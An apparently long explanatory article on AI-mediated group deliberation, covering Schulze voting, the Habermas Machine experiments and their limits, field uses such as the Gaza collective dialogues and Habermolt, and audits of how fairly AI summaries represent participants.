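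Sometimes no option beats all the others. Suppose that in a group of nine, four people rank the options A, B, C, three rank them C, A, B, and two rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B by seven to two, B beats C by six to three, and C beats A by five to four, so the results form a cycle. Schulze's method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, each as strong as its weakest link. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of six, the lower of seven and six, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of only five. A also beats B with a strength of seven, while B's only chain to A runs through C and has a strength of five. A therefore wins, and the method overrides C's victory over A, the narrowest of the three.

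### Near-copies of a statement

According to *habermas machine*, the designers chose this method because it is hard to manipulate by strategic voting and is independent of clones. Clones are options so alike that every voter ranks them next to each other. Independence means that adding a clone neither helps nor harms the options outside the set of clones.

Suppose the drafting model also produces B′, which is identical to B except that it calls the trial a "pilot". The two members who put A first now rank A, B, B′, C. The fifth ranks B, B′, A, C, and the two who put C first prefer "pilot" and rank C, B′, B, A. B still beats A and C by three to two, and it beats B′ by the same margin. If one more member had preferred "pilot", B′ would have won instead, but the group would still have chosen the same proposal, so having two versions of B does not help A or C.

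Other rules can fail this test, such as a points system in which last place earns nothing and each higher place earns one point more. On the original ballots, B wins with six points to A's five and C's four. If we add A′, a slightly worse copy of A that everyone ranks just below A, then A rises to ten points and B to nine. A now wins, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Under the Schulze method, B still beats every rival by three to two.

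This property matters more here than in most elections because one model writes all the candidate statements from the same few paragraphs. Tessler and colleagues added no mechanism to make the drafts diverse and only blocked exact duplicates. Under a points system, a model that tends to write variations on one position could tip the result towards it.

Independence of clones applies only if no member ranks another draft between two near-copies. Also, no counting method can elect a position that is missing from the drafts. If all sixteen drafts proposed a local trial, the two people who want to keep the age at 18 could choose only between versions of the trial. Tessler and colleagues accept this point in their 2026 account, saying that the drafts should on average reflect the spread of opinion in the group.

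### Scores instead of rankings in 2022

The system that Bakker and colleagues built in 2022 also wrote sixteen drafts and scored them with a reward model, but it combined the scores directly. It used a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns several people's levels of satisfaction into one figure for the group. For n people with predicted scores u₁ to uₙ, the formula is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

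The number α sets how much inequality between members counts against a draft. When α is zero, W is the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian choice. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so W is instead the nth root of the product of the scores. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group. Bakker and colleagues call this last version Rawlsian, after Rawls's view that a society should choose the arrangement best for its worst-off members.

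The following invented scores for three drafts, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), show how much can depend on α:

| Draft | Scores of the five members | Average | Fifth root of product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7, 7, 7, 6, 1 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Q | 6, 6, 6, 5, 3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 3 |
| R | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

The average selects P, which four people like very much and the fifth strongly dislikes. The product selects Q, which the fifth dislikes less. The Rawlsian rule selects R, even though nobody agrees with it (a score of 4 means "neutral"). More data could make the scores more accurate, but to choose a column, the designers would still have to decide whether a group statement should please as many people as possible or avoid leaving anyone badly dissatisfied.

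With real groups, the choice of rule made less difference than the table suggests. Bakker and colleagues had people rate drafts the system selected under each of the three rules, and no rule did better than the others by its own standard. In the one comparison with a clear difference, the lowest rating in a group was higher for the utilitarian drafts than for the Rawlsian ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the utilitarian rule was already raising the ratings of the least satisfied members, so the three rules tended to favour similar drafts.

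Tessler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why the later system replaced scores with rankings. Averaging scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which is doubtful, and it rewards exaggeration. If the fifth member wrote an opinion that raised her predicted score for Q from 3 to 7, Q's average would rise to 6.0 and overtake P's. With rankings, she could at most put Q first, and P would still beat Q by four to one.

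But rankings also don't show how strongly the fifth member objects. Given the scores in the table, the other four rank P first, so P wins under the Schulze method whether she mildly dislikes it or detests it. In this respect, the 2024 system protects a lone opponent less than its predecessor would have with a high α. She can still submit a critique in step 3, and the designers point out that they could change the counting rule to give minorities more weight.

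Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the drafts depend on what the members write, since a fluent model might produce agreeable texts that any group would like. They sometimes left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone, and compared the ratings. Members whose opinions they had left out agreed with the draft about half a point less on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality much the same. This is good evidence that the system responds to the particular people in the group. But half a point is a modest difference, and much of a draft's appeal may still come from qualities that any reader would like.

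### What the training rewards

Tessler and colleagues say the system's aim is to maximise endorsement. To that end, the drafting model imitates statements that people found well written and well argued, and the reward model learns to predict which of two statements a given person will prefer. The researchers never rewarded either model for getting a fact right or for giving a reason that would survive an objection, so these qualities affect the training only as far as participants noticed and valued them.

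The training data also leave out people who rated inconsistently. In 2022 participants rated every draft twice, and Bakker and colleagues discarded the ratings of those whose two answers were too inconsistent, which removed 496 of the 1,524 people who had supplied training data. Most of them were probably careless, and the filter was a sensible way to exclude random clicking. But it could also have removed people who changed their minds on a second reading, so the reward model learned mainly from people with steady reactions.

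The system does not check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it. If several members of the voting-age group wrote that no European country lets sixteen-year-olds vote in national elections, a draft might repeat the claim, although Austria has allowed it since 2007. A false belief that everyone shares could even help a statement win. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement and recommend using the system as one part of a larger process. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, but the online assembly of 2023 skipped that stage.

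Members also cannot answer one another. Suppose an opponent of votes at 16 writes that teenagers would vote as their parents do, and a supporter knows of research that suggests otherwise. She doesn't see what the opponent wrote. She can mention the research in her own opinion or critique, but the opponent will see only whatever part of it the system works into the next statement. But members can write frankly, without worrying about how the others will judge them.

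This arrangement affects how much their agreement can count as evidence. All the members write their opinions before they see anything from the group, so nobody follows a respected first speaker. Those opinions are about as independent as a group's judgements can be. The endorsements come later and are less independent, since all five people are reacting to the same few texts by the same model. A well-written sentence that hides a weak argument may mislead all of them.

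### Tables of ten

The experiments used groups of no more than five people, but the designers hope to include many more. Language models can now process thousands of opinions at once, so the length of the input is no longer the main obstacle. Tessler and colleagues worry more that a system designed to win endorsement from a very large group might write something short and bland. People would also find it hard to check a statement presented as expressing a thousand opinions, some of which the model might have made up.

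Tessler and colleagues propose dividing the work. A thousand residents discussing a local question would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find a statement for each table. It would then look for common ground among the statements from each group of ten tables, and finally among the statements from the ten groups. The process would produce 111 winning statements instead of one. A resident could compare her table's statement with what its ten members had written, then see how it was used at the later stages. Researchers have used a similar method to summarise whole books with a model that could read only a few pages at a time. Tessler and colleagues call the idea promising but say it needs testing in real settings.

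If the statement at each level followed a majority of six in ten, 216 of the 1,000 residents could determine the final text, with six people at each of six tables in each of six groups of tables. Elections with several tiers have the same problem. Seating could also affect how much influence a minority has. A hundred people who share a view could shape the statements of ten tables if they sat together, but their view might disappear at the first level if they sat one to a table. The system is supposed to look for compromises, so the real effect should be milder than these figures suggest. Organisers could reduce it further by letting all the residents rank the final drafts, which would take each of them only a few minutes.

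## What the Habermas Machine experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system in seven experiments in 2023. The total of 5,734 participants includes 2,473 people who supplied training data. Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website, and Tessler and colleagues noted in 2026 that the training sample had too few people over 65. They published their planned sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to pick flattering results, but some findings below come from exploratory analyses outside that plan.

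| Experiment | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Human mediator | 439 | The machine's statements and those of a participant acting as mediator |
| Three main cohorts | 1,692 | Initial and revised statements; members' views before and after |
| Critique exclusion | 245 | Statements written with and without the members' critiques |
| Opinion exposure | 372 | Members' views before and after rating one another's opinions, with no group statement |
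| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Members' views before and after, in a sample matched to the UK population |

The experiments tested whether people liked the statements and whether their opinions moved closer together. The researchers had trained the system only to write statements people would like.

### The machine against lay mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received instructions on writing a good group statement and a bonus for each statement the group preferred, which could raise their base pay by about half. In each of four rounds, the other members compared the mediator's statement with one from the machine.

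Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. These are shares of all comparisons, though *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives the 56 per cent as a share of participants. A member who preferred the machine's statement on two questions and the mediator's on two counts equally towards both figures. Members also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, with odds of a higher rating about 1.36 times as great. For example, if half the ratings of the mediators' statements were "agree" or better, about 58 per cent of the ratings of the machine's would be.

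Some of this advantage came from length. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and participants tended to favour longer statements. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers controlled for length.

The mediators were amateurs, and this experiment had no critique round, so the members compared first attempts. A professional mediator would normally question the parties and return with a better proposal. The result shows that the machine writes a somewhat more popular first statement than a motivated lay person. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on its speed, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

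Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, also rated the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative and more logical. They also thought these captured the majority's view better and were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, whether they included the minority's view, or how polarising they were. The article's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The detailed results support this only if fairness means keeping the writer's opinion out of the text.

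The researchers also tested versions of the system with parts removed to see which parts mattered. Tessler and colleagues reported in 2026 that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. Choosing a draft to suit the particular group therefore seems to have mattered more than training the model to write well. The small reward model also predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model of the time. But the researchers only prompted Gemini, without training it for the task, and *habermas machine* calls one of their two ways of getting rankings from it "pretty strange". Current models are far stronger, so this comparison reveals little about how they would perform with the same instructions.

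### What the critiques added

At the end of each round in the main cohorts, members chose between the first winning statement and a revised one that the system wrote after receiving their critiques. They chose the revised statement in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of cases in the three cohorts.

The members could have preferred the revised statement even if the critiques were useless. It came last, and they had just spent several minutes working on it. People tend to value things more after putting effort into them, so the members might have preferred any statement they saw at that point.

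Tessler and colleagues therefore ran the critique-exclusion experiment with 50 new groups. Everyone wrote critiques as before and then ranked a new set of statements. The system had used the critiques in writing some of these statements but not others. Members now saw all the statements at the same stage, after the same effort, so only the use of the critiques differed. They still ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher, and the difference remained after a control for length. This is among the most convincing results in the study because it isolates the effect of the participants' critiques and shows that they improved the text by the participants' own standards.

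### Whether the groups became less divided

Before and after the whole session, each participant rated her agreement with a position such as "taxes are too high". The researchers turned these ratings into a group agreement index, the gap between the percentage of members on one side and the percentage on the other. A four-to-one split scores 60 (80 minus 20), a three-to-two split scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100.

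The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts, an average of about eight points. It rises by 40 points when one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, so an eight-point rise is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, or about one more group in six.

The index doesn't measure how strongly people hold their views. A member who moves from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" changes it as much as one who moves from one extreme to the other. It also rises when a neutral member joins the larger side. So a group that scores 100 may include someone who only just agrees.

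The opinion-exposure experiment tested whether people would converge just from learning what the others in their group thought. Participants in 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement. Their agreement index fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from no change, so reading four other people's paragraphs was not enough to bring a group closer to agreement.

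The article's summary describes these participants as having "directly exchanged views", which overstates their interaction. Nobody could answer an objection or ask what someone meant, so the experiment does not show that real discussions fail to reduce division.

In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people answer questions, receive balanced information, discuss the issues in small groups and answer again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares earlier deliberative polls with new one-to-one conversations between people and six language models on the same questions. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change detectably in the conversations with models. Yet 44 per cent of the people who talked to a model about American political issues said that it had changed their views. This suggests that a model can change many people's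 opinions without narrowing the gap between political groups.

Tessler and colleagues also found evidence that the convergence did not depend on a machine. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds in which the group had preferred the human mediator's statement, they found that views converged to a similar extent. They suspect that caucus mediation may cause the convergence, whoever the mediator is. This is plausible, but the members in those rounds had also read a statement by the machine, and the analysis covers only rounds in which the human mediator did well.

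### Two answers about the same statement

In the survey at the end of each round, participants in the main cohorts said their view had not changed in 60.3 per cent of cases, had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 per cent, and had changed in some other way in 4.6 per cent. When choosing the text that best expressed their current view, they picked the final group statement in 66.6 per cent of cases and the opinion they had written at the start in 33.3 per cent.

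If the same people answered both questions, participants reported no change in about 60 of every 100 cases and favoured the group statement in about 67. In at least about 27 of every 100 cases, then, a participant said both that her view had not changed and that the group's text expressed it better than her own paragraph.

She could consistently choose the group statement and report no change of view. She wrote her paragraph in five minutes, and the group statement was longer and more polished. It may have included a qualification she had always accepted but hadn't thought to mention. She may also have shifted slightly without noticing, or chosen the group's text to be agreeable. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, but at least 27 of the 67 choices in favour of the group statement, or two in five, came from people who reported no change of view, so we can't treat every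 endorsement as a sign that the statement persuaded someone.

The more strongly a member endorsed the final statement, the more her later rating reflected the others' initial positions. Tessler and colleagues take this to suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift their views. That reading favours persuasion, but the result could have another explanation. A person already inclined to meet the others halfway will probably both shift her rating and like a compromise statement.

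Tessler and colleagues report that participants felt they had influenced the outcome most of the time and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This makes it less likely that they were giving in, though people do not always notice what influences them.

### Majorities and minorities

About 77 per cent of discussions in the main cohorts began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, depending on the cohort, and the initial minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

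The drift towards the majority is stronger than it appears from these figures. In a group split four to one, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it. If everyone were equally likely to change sides, the minority would usually gain. Since the majority gained more often, people in the minority must have been considerably more likely to change sides than people in the majority.

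The group statements followed a different pattern. Tessler and colleagues compared them with the members' opinions using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they embedded a plain yes ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a plain no, drew a line between the two, and measured where each text fell along it. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group statement's position on that line.

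Suppose the majority's opinions average +1 on this line and the minority's average −1. A statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.29 falls at 0.71 − 0.29, or +0.42. With a weight of 0.36 it falls at +0.28, closer to the middle but still on the majority's side.

Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and the initial statements gave them a proportionate weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first statement leaned towards the majority, so the minority had more to criticise, and the system took up those criticisms.

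So dissenters gained influence over the text while the group's opinions moved away from them. Perhaps a person who finds her worry in the statement feels able to join the others. In the voting-age group, an opponent might accept a local trial once the text says that schools must first teach pupils about politics. Whether this treats her fairly depends on whether the statement answered her objection or only mentioned it, and the weights don't show which it did. According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, Bakker and Tessler have acknowledged that such a system could favour majority opinions and subtly marginalise minority ones.

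### The virtual citizens' assembly

The 2023 assembly tested whether the results would hold for a sample that resembled the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. Its 200 members met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced participants had, and their groups also became less divided.

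Because every group discussed the same questions, Tessler and colleagues could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
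| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and more marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

The drift towards majorities cannot easily explain the asylum result. Only 39 per cent supported easier entry at the start, so a process that merely strengthened the larger side should have reduced that figure. The same applies to national pride. Some other influence must have pushed many separate groups in one direction.

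That influence may have been good arguments. Habermas expects people who reason freely to be moved by the same reasons, and Tessler and colleagues interpret the shifts along these lines. But the same model also wrote the statements for every group. If it tended to phrase the case for easier entry more sympathetically than the case against, it would have nudged all the groups in the same direction. Without a comparison group that discussed these nine questions with a different mediator, we cannot tell from the shifts alone which explanation is right.

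### Why the bias tests are weak evidence of neutrality

Tessler and colleagues tested the second explanation with the same embedding method. For each group and question in the assembly, they calculated how many of the statements fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If slanted statements had moved people, groups that saw more of these should have moved further towards agreeing. They found no statistically significant link. A similar test in the main cohorts found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved towards the majority.

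The assembly estimate was 0.11, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to 0.26. That range includes zero as well as effects more than twice the size of the estimate, so the data are consistent with either a neutral model or one that moderately influences opinion. The test may have found no clear effect because there was none or because it was too weak to detect one.

The measure is also noisy. Positions on the embedding line accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in how participants rated their own stance. Random noise in a measure makes a real link look weaker than it is. The problem may be worse for group statements than for opinions, because nearly all group statements fall between the members' views, where a small error can put a statement on the wrong side of the median.

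Even a perfect measurement on this line would miss several kinds of slant. The 2022 speed-limit draft turned one participant's reasons for lower limits into topics for public education. A text can be halfway between yes and no while using one side's vocabulary, omitting the other side's best argument or presenting a disputed figure as fact. Tessler and colleagues call the embedding measure imperfect because common ground is often a new way of framing the issue, which a scale between two old positions cannot represent. *habermas machine* describes the analysis as "pretty ad hoc".

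Finally, comparing groups is a poor way to find an influence they all share. If every statement about prisons leaned slightly towards releasing people, every group would have received about the same push, and the small differences between groups would be mostly chance. Comparing results across questions could reveal some of this influence, but there were only nine questions. A better test would randomly assign groups to read statements deliberately slanted one way or the other, or statements from different models, and compare how their opinions moved.

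### Field uses since 2024

Researchers have so far built on these experiments more than they have repeated them. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows what happens when people use similar methods outside an experiment, but it lacks the controls that made the 2023 experiments informative.

The most serious use took place during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's work between April and July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations. They first held separate online dialogues with Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, then a joint dialogue with about 120 people from all three groups.

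Participants answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. The organisers selected answers that seemed to have support on every side, and a GPT-4 model condensed them into short statements, keeping the participants' own words where it could. Native speakers checked the results, and then everyone voted on the final list. The organisers scored each statement by its support in the group that favoured it least, so a statement with 95, 90 and 84 per cent support in the three groups would score 84.

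All five demands to world leaders scored at least 90 per cent. The participants' top priority, an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, scored 92 per cent. Among five messages to people in the region, recognising both peoples' right to self-determination scored highest, at 96 per cent, and a demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements scored lowest, at 84 per cent.

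These figures are striking for such a time, but the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part. The organisers had also filtered the material for broad support before the final vote, so high scores were to be expected. Konya and colleagues point out that selecting for agreement favours bland and abstract statements, and they call the project a case study, not research. The model's main practical contribution was to synthesise in a few hours what can take negotiators months.

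One of the project's most useful agreements came from people talking to each other. Israeli participants had listed justifying the October 7th attack as something they would not accept from the other side. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the list, some worried that this would also rule out explaining why the attack happened. They worked out a distinction between claiming the attack was right and analysing its causes, and only the first remained unacceptable. People in later discussions could use the distinction to approach other hard subjects. A system that only merges private opinions might have drafted such a distinction, but it would not have let the participants work it out together.

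*Habermolt* removes people from the discussion more than the 2024 system did. Each user's AI agent interviews her, stores what it learns, and writes opinions and ranks statements for her, usually while she is away. By May 2026 the public platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes resembled one another more than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes opened with the same phrase. Users can correct anything their agent has written, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents ever revised one.

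The platform's developers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. The judges rated the deployed method, in which agents write and rank the statements, as the most representative. But they gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for those of a single model told to be specific. The developers conclude that agents do not recognise the more specific statements as their own, but the judges' ratings differed sharply on this. One rated the specific statement as more representative of the agents than a plain summary in 26 per cent of clear-cut comparisons, and the other did so in 87 per cent. A trade-off between representativeness and specificity is plausible, and Konya and colleagues report something similar from human votes, but these scores are weak evidence of its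 size.

Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes a more cautious combination of technology and discussion, in a London consultation on adult social care. More than 1,200 residents first answered a question online. The platform could predict how residents would vote on answers they had not seen, and so where they would agree. The council decided not to use those predictions because the provider had not resolved the council's technical queries. A panel of 41 residents then heard from experts and discussed the subject in small groups, and 30 of them returned for the last phase. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that the panel's final expectations of government, the council and others won between 83 and 97 per cent support, above the panel's own 73 per cent threshold for consensus.

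Camden's residents worked out the expectations in their own sessions, so their figures do not test AI drafting, but they are a useful comparison for the high scores elsewhere. A group that hears evidence, talks and amends its proposals can also reach near-unanimity, so a score above 90 per cent does not by itself show that a machine found agreement people could not have found without it. However, the Camden panel had lost a quarter of its members by then, and those who stayed may have been more satisfied than those who left.

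### What the experiments did not measure

None of the seven experiments assessed whether the reasons in a statement were good. Participants rated how well it argued its case, and outside raters judged whether it was illogical, but these were only readers' impressions. Nobody checked whether its factual claims were true or whether it answered the best objection. Tessler and colleagues explain that they deliberately set aside the quality of information to focus on combining opinions fairly. That was a reasonable way to divide a hard problem, but it means a group could have agreed on a mistake and counted as a success. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* argues that endorsement is too narrow a measure of deliberation, and that participants must also be able to trace how a system has used their contributions and to contest the result.

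The experiments also did not test whether the changes lasted. Participants gave their second ratings at the end of the same session. The assembly met three times, but it discussed three new questions each week. Some people who moved towards the group may have moved back within days, after talking to friends or reading the news, and others may have moved further as they kept thinking. A follow-up survey a month later, with the opinion-exposure groups as a comparison, would have been a simple way to find out.

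We know least about what people do after they agree. The participants discussed national policies they had no power to change, and no decision depended on their answers. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would still take part in good faith if something real were at stake, or would misstate their opinions to pull the group statement their way. They also suggest that an agreement may be harder to carry out when the parties have never met or had a chance to build trust. Marking "agree" on a seven-point scale did not commit participants to doing anything, unlike the hill village's agreement, which required each household to leave its sluice shut on nine nights out of ten.

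## Audits of whether AI summaries represent the participants

A group statement can record an agreement only if it accurately reports what the members think. In the Habermas Machine experiments, each person could compare a short text with the paragraph she had just written. When a model condenses a thousand comments for a city council, most contributors never see the result, and an official could check it only by reading all of them. Researchers have therefore started to audit such summaries and to design systems with fairness built in.

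It helps to separate three properties. A text is faithful if it attributes to the participants only what they said or plainly meant. It is fair between groups if each group has influence over it in proportion to its size, which is the standard most of this research uses. It is accepted if the participants endorse it. Suppose ten residents discuss closing their high street to cars on Saturdays. Six want to close it, and four, who run shops there, want to keep it open. A model could write a text with any one of these properties and neither of the others:

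- Five accurate sentences give the six residents' case, including one man's remark that shopkeepers only care about money, and the text ends "Others disagree." It is faithful, but the shopkeepers' reasons are missing. All ten reject it, because the remark embarrasses the other five who want the closure.
- A proposal would close the street on six Saturdays in every ten and adds that everyone expects trade to recover. The split is fair, but nobody said anything about trade recovering, and nobody wants a timetable that drivers can't remember.
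- A statement says that all the residents would support the closure once parking improves. All ten endorse it, the six because it promises a closure and the four because they expect to wait years for the parking. But nobody had mentioned parking, and only the six got what they asked for.

Evidence of one property is therefore weak evidence of the others. The endorsement ratings in the 2024 study measured acceptance, and the weights that Tessler and colleagues estimated for minority opinions are relevant to fairness. Neither shows that the statements reported participants' views accurately.

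### Three thousand opinions and a trained judge

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as what people thought of tipping. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

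Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, six to each. Each judge first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

None of these judges had written the opinions being summarized. A high rating for representativeness therefore means that the summary suited a stranger's view, and a judge with a common view might give a high rating even to a summary that distorted its sources. The people who wrote the opinions never checked the summaries for mistakes, so the study provides little evidence about how faithful the summaries were to their sources.

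Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the ratings from a question, an opinion and a summary, so that they could score more summaries than people could read. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.48 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same test. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in ratings. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, the correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The trained model is thus reasonable for comparing averages over hundreds of opinions on familiar topics, but a poor guide to whether a particular person would feel represented.

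Zhu and colleagues used it to score 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The averages ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but did not improve further with up to 300.

### The gap for minority opinions

To study minority opinions more closely, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether they thought their opinions differed from most Americans', and counted those who said yes as the minority. The trained judge scored minority opinions as less well represented in every model's summaries, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

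These gaps are larger than they look. To fit two kinds of rating on one scale, the researchers converted a range of −1 to 7 into a range of 0 to 1, so the five-point scale people used to rate the summaries takes up only half of the new range. A gap of 0.08 is therefore a noticeable difference of 0.64 of a point on the original five-point scale, and a gap of 0.02 is a slight difference of 0.16 of a point.

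People can be wrong about whether most others share their opinion. Zhu and colleagues therefore also used an embedding model to pick out unusual opinions on all ten original questions. These scored 0.036 lower than the rest on average, whereas opinions picked at random scored only 0.001 lower. Since two ways of identifying minorities gave the same result, mistaken self-descriptions probably don't explain the gap, although both tests depend on the same imperfect judge.

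A gap in representation also doesn't prove that the summaries were unfair. Any proportionate summary will give less room to rare opinions. Giving an opinion held by 5 per cent of people as much room as one held by 60 per cent would mislead a policymaker about the balance of views. The researchers asked the models only for an overall summary and did not tell them to cover unusual views. An audit of fairness would have to specify how much room each group was due and measure the shortfall.

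Zhu and colleagues also warn in their abstract that summaries depend on the order in which a model receives the opinions, but their own detailed test does not support this. They gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and compared how well the summaries represented comments from different parts of each list. The scores rose and fell without a consistent pattern, and the researchers conclude that position was not a major source of bias. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites them for the warning in the abstract.

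### Simulated groups that agree too often

Some researchers have language models play the participants. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether groups of these models reach agreement about as often as the people they imitate.

The task was a well-known logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4. Since the puzzle has a right answer, researchers can tell whether a group's agreed answer is correct.

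Shao created one AI agent for each human participant in 100 recorded discussions. Each agent started from the answer that person had given before the discussion, because the model would otherwise have solved the puzzle far more often than people do. Shao ran the agents in a chat mode and in a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it replies.

The share of human groups that agreed depends on how silent members are counted. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. If the silent members' last recorded answers count, 24 per cent of the human groups were unanimous at the end. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, 51 per cent were unanimous, compared with 85 per cent for the chat agents and 96 per cent for the reasoning agents. These gaps of 34 and 44 points each have a margin of error of about 15 points. Shao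 chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the one planned in advance gave larger gaps.

Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same, so the agents could not rely on remembering the usual answer. The table covers all 100 groups and counts silent people's last answers.

| Groups | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer | Did not all agree |
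|---|---|---|---|
| People, original puzzle | 11% | 13% | 76% |
| Chat agents, original puzzle | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Chat agents, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Reasoning agents, original puzzle | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Reasoning agents, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% | 1% |

On the reworded puzzle, the reasoning agents were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. When Shao hid the other agents' messages on the original puzzle, 91 per cent of the reasoning groups were still unanimous. This suggests that they agreed mostly because they were copies of one model, which tends to reach the same answer each time. The chat agents depended much more on one another, and the share of their groups that were unanimous fell from 87 to 31 per cent when the messages were hidden.

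In the earlier calculation about the village's water rule, five independent approvals were much stronger evidence than one approval that four other people followed. Approvals from five copies of a model are closer to the second case, whether the copies influence one another or just give similar judgments.

The study covers one puzzle and mainly one model, although a second model also agreed more often than people did. Shao reports the opposite error on a subjective task, where the agents converged too little. So nobody can correct a simulated rate of agreement by subtracting a fixed amount, least of all on political questions, which have no established correct answers. Simulations may still help find faults in a procedure before people try it. But even an accurate simulation would only predict an agreement, and, as Dworkin argued about hypothetical contracts, people are not bound by agreements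 they never made.

### Agents with real users

In *Habermolt*, each agent acts for a real person, who can correct it. The agent looks through the open deliberations at intervals its user has chosen and joins those where it judges that it has sufficient notes on the user's views. It writes an opinion and ranks the candidate statements on the user's behalf, and it may add a statement of its own. The platform then picks the winning statement by the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does.

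Because deliberations stay open, new statements keep arriving after agents have submitted their rankings. The platform places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agent returns. The current winner may therefore depend partly on placements that neither the users nor their agents chose.

Opinions that agents write from stored notes resemble one another, which suggests that the model fills gaps in the notes about a user with its own defaults. Longer notes did not make these opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably with a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as alike. However, the developers had only 33 interview-based opinions for comparison, so the difference in similarity could partly reflect who was interviewed or what the interviews were about.

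Each week the platform emails users about the action by their agent that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them, but, as the earlier figures showed, hardly anyone makes corrections. When a user does correct her agent, the change usually carries over to its notes and so to its later opinions. Mistaken opinions in similar past deliberations remain, so the more active an agent is, the more its user has to fix by hand. The developers have language models' judgements of how well the winning statements represented people, but no ratings from the users themselves. A user who never objects may be satisfied or may never have looked.

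### A proportional set of statements

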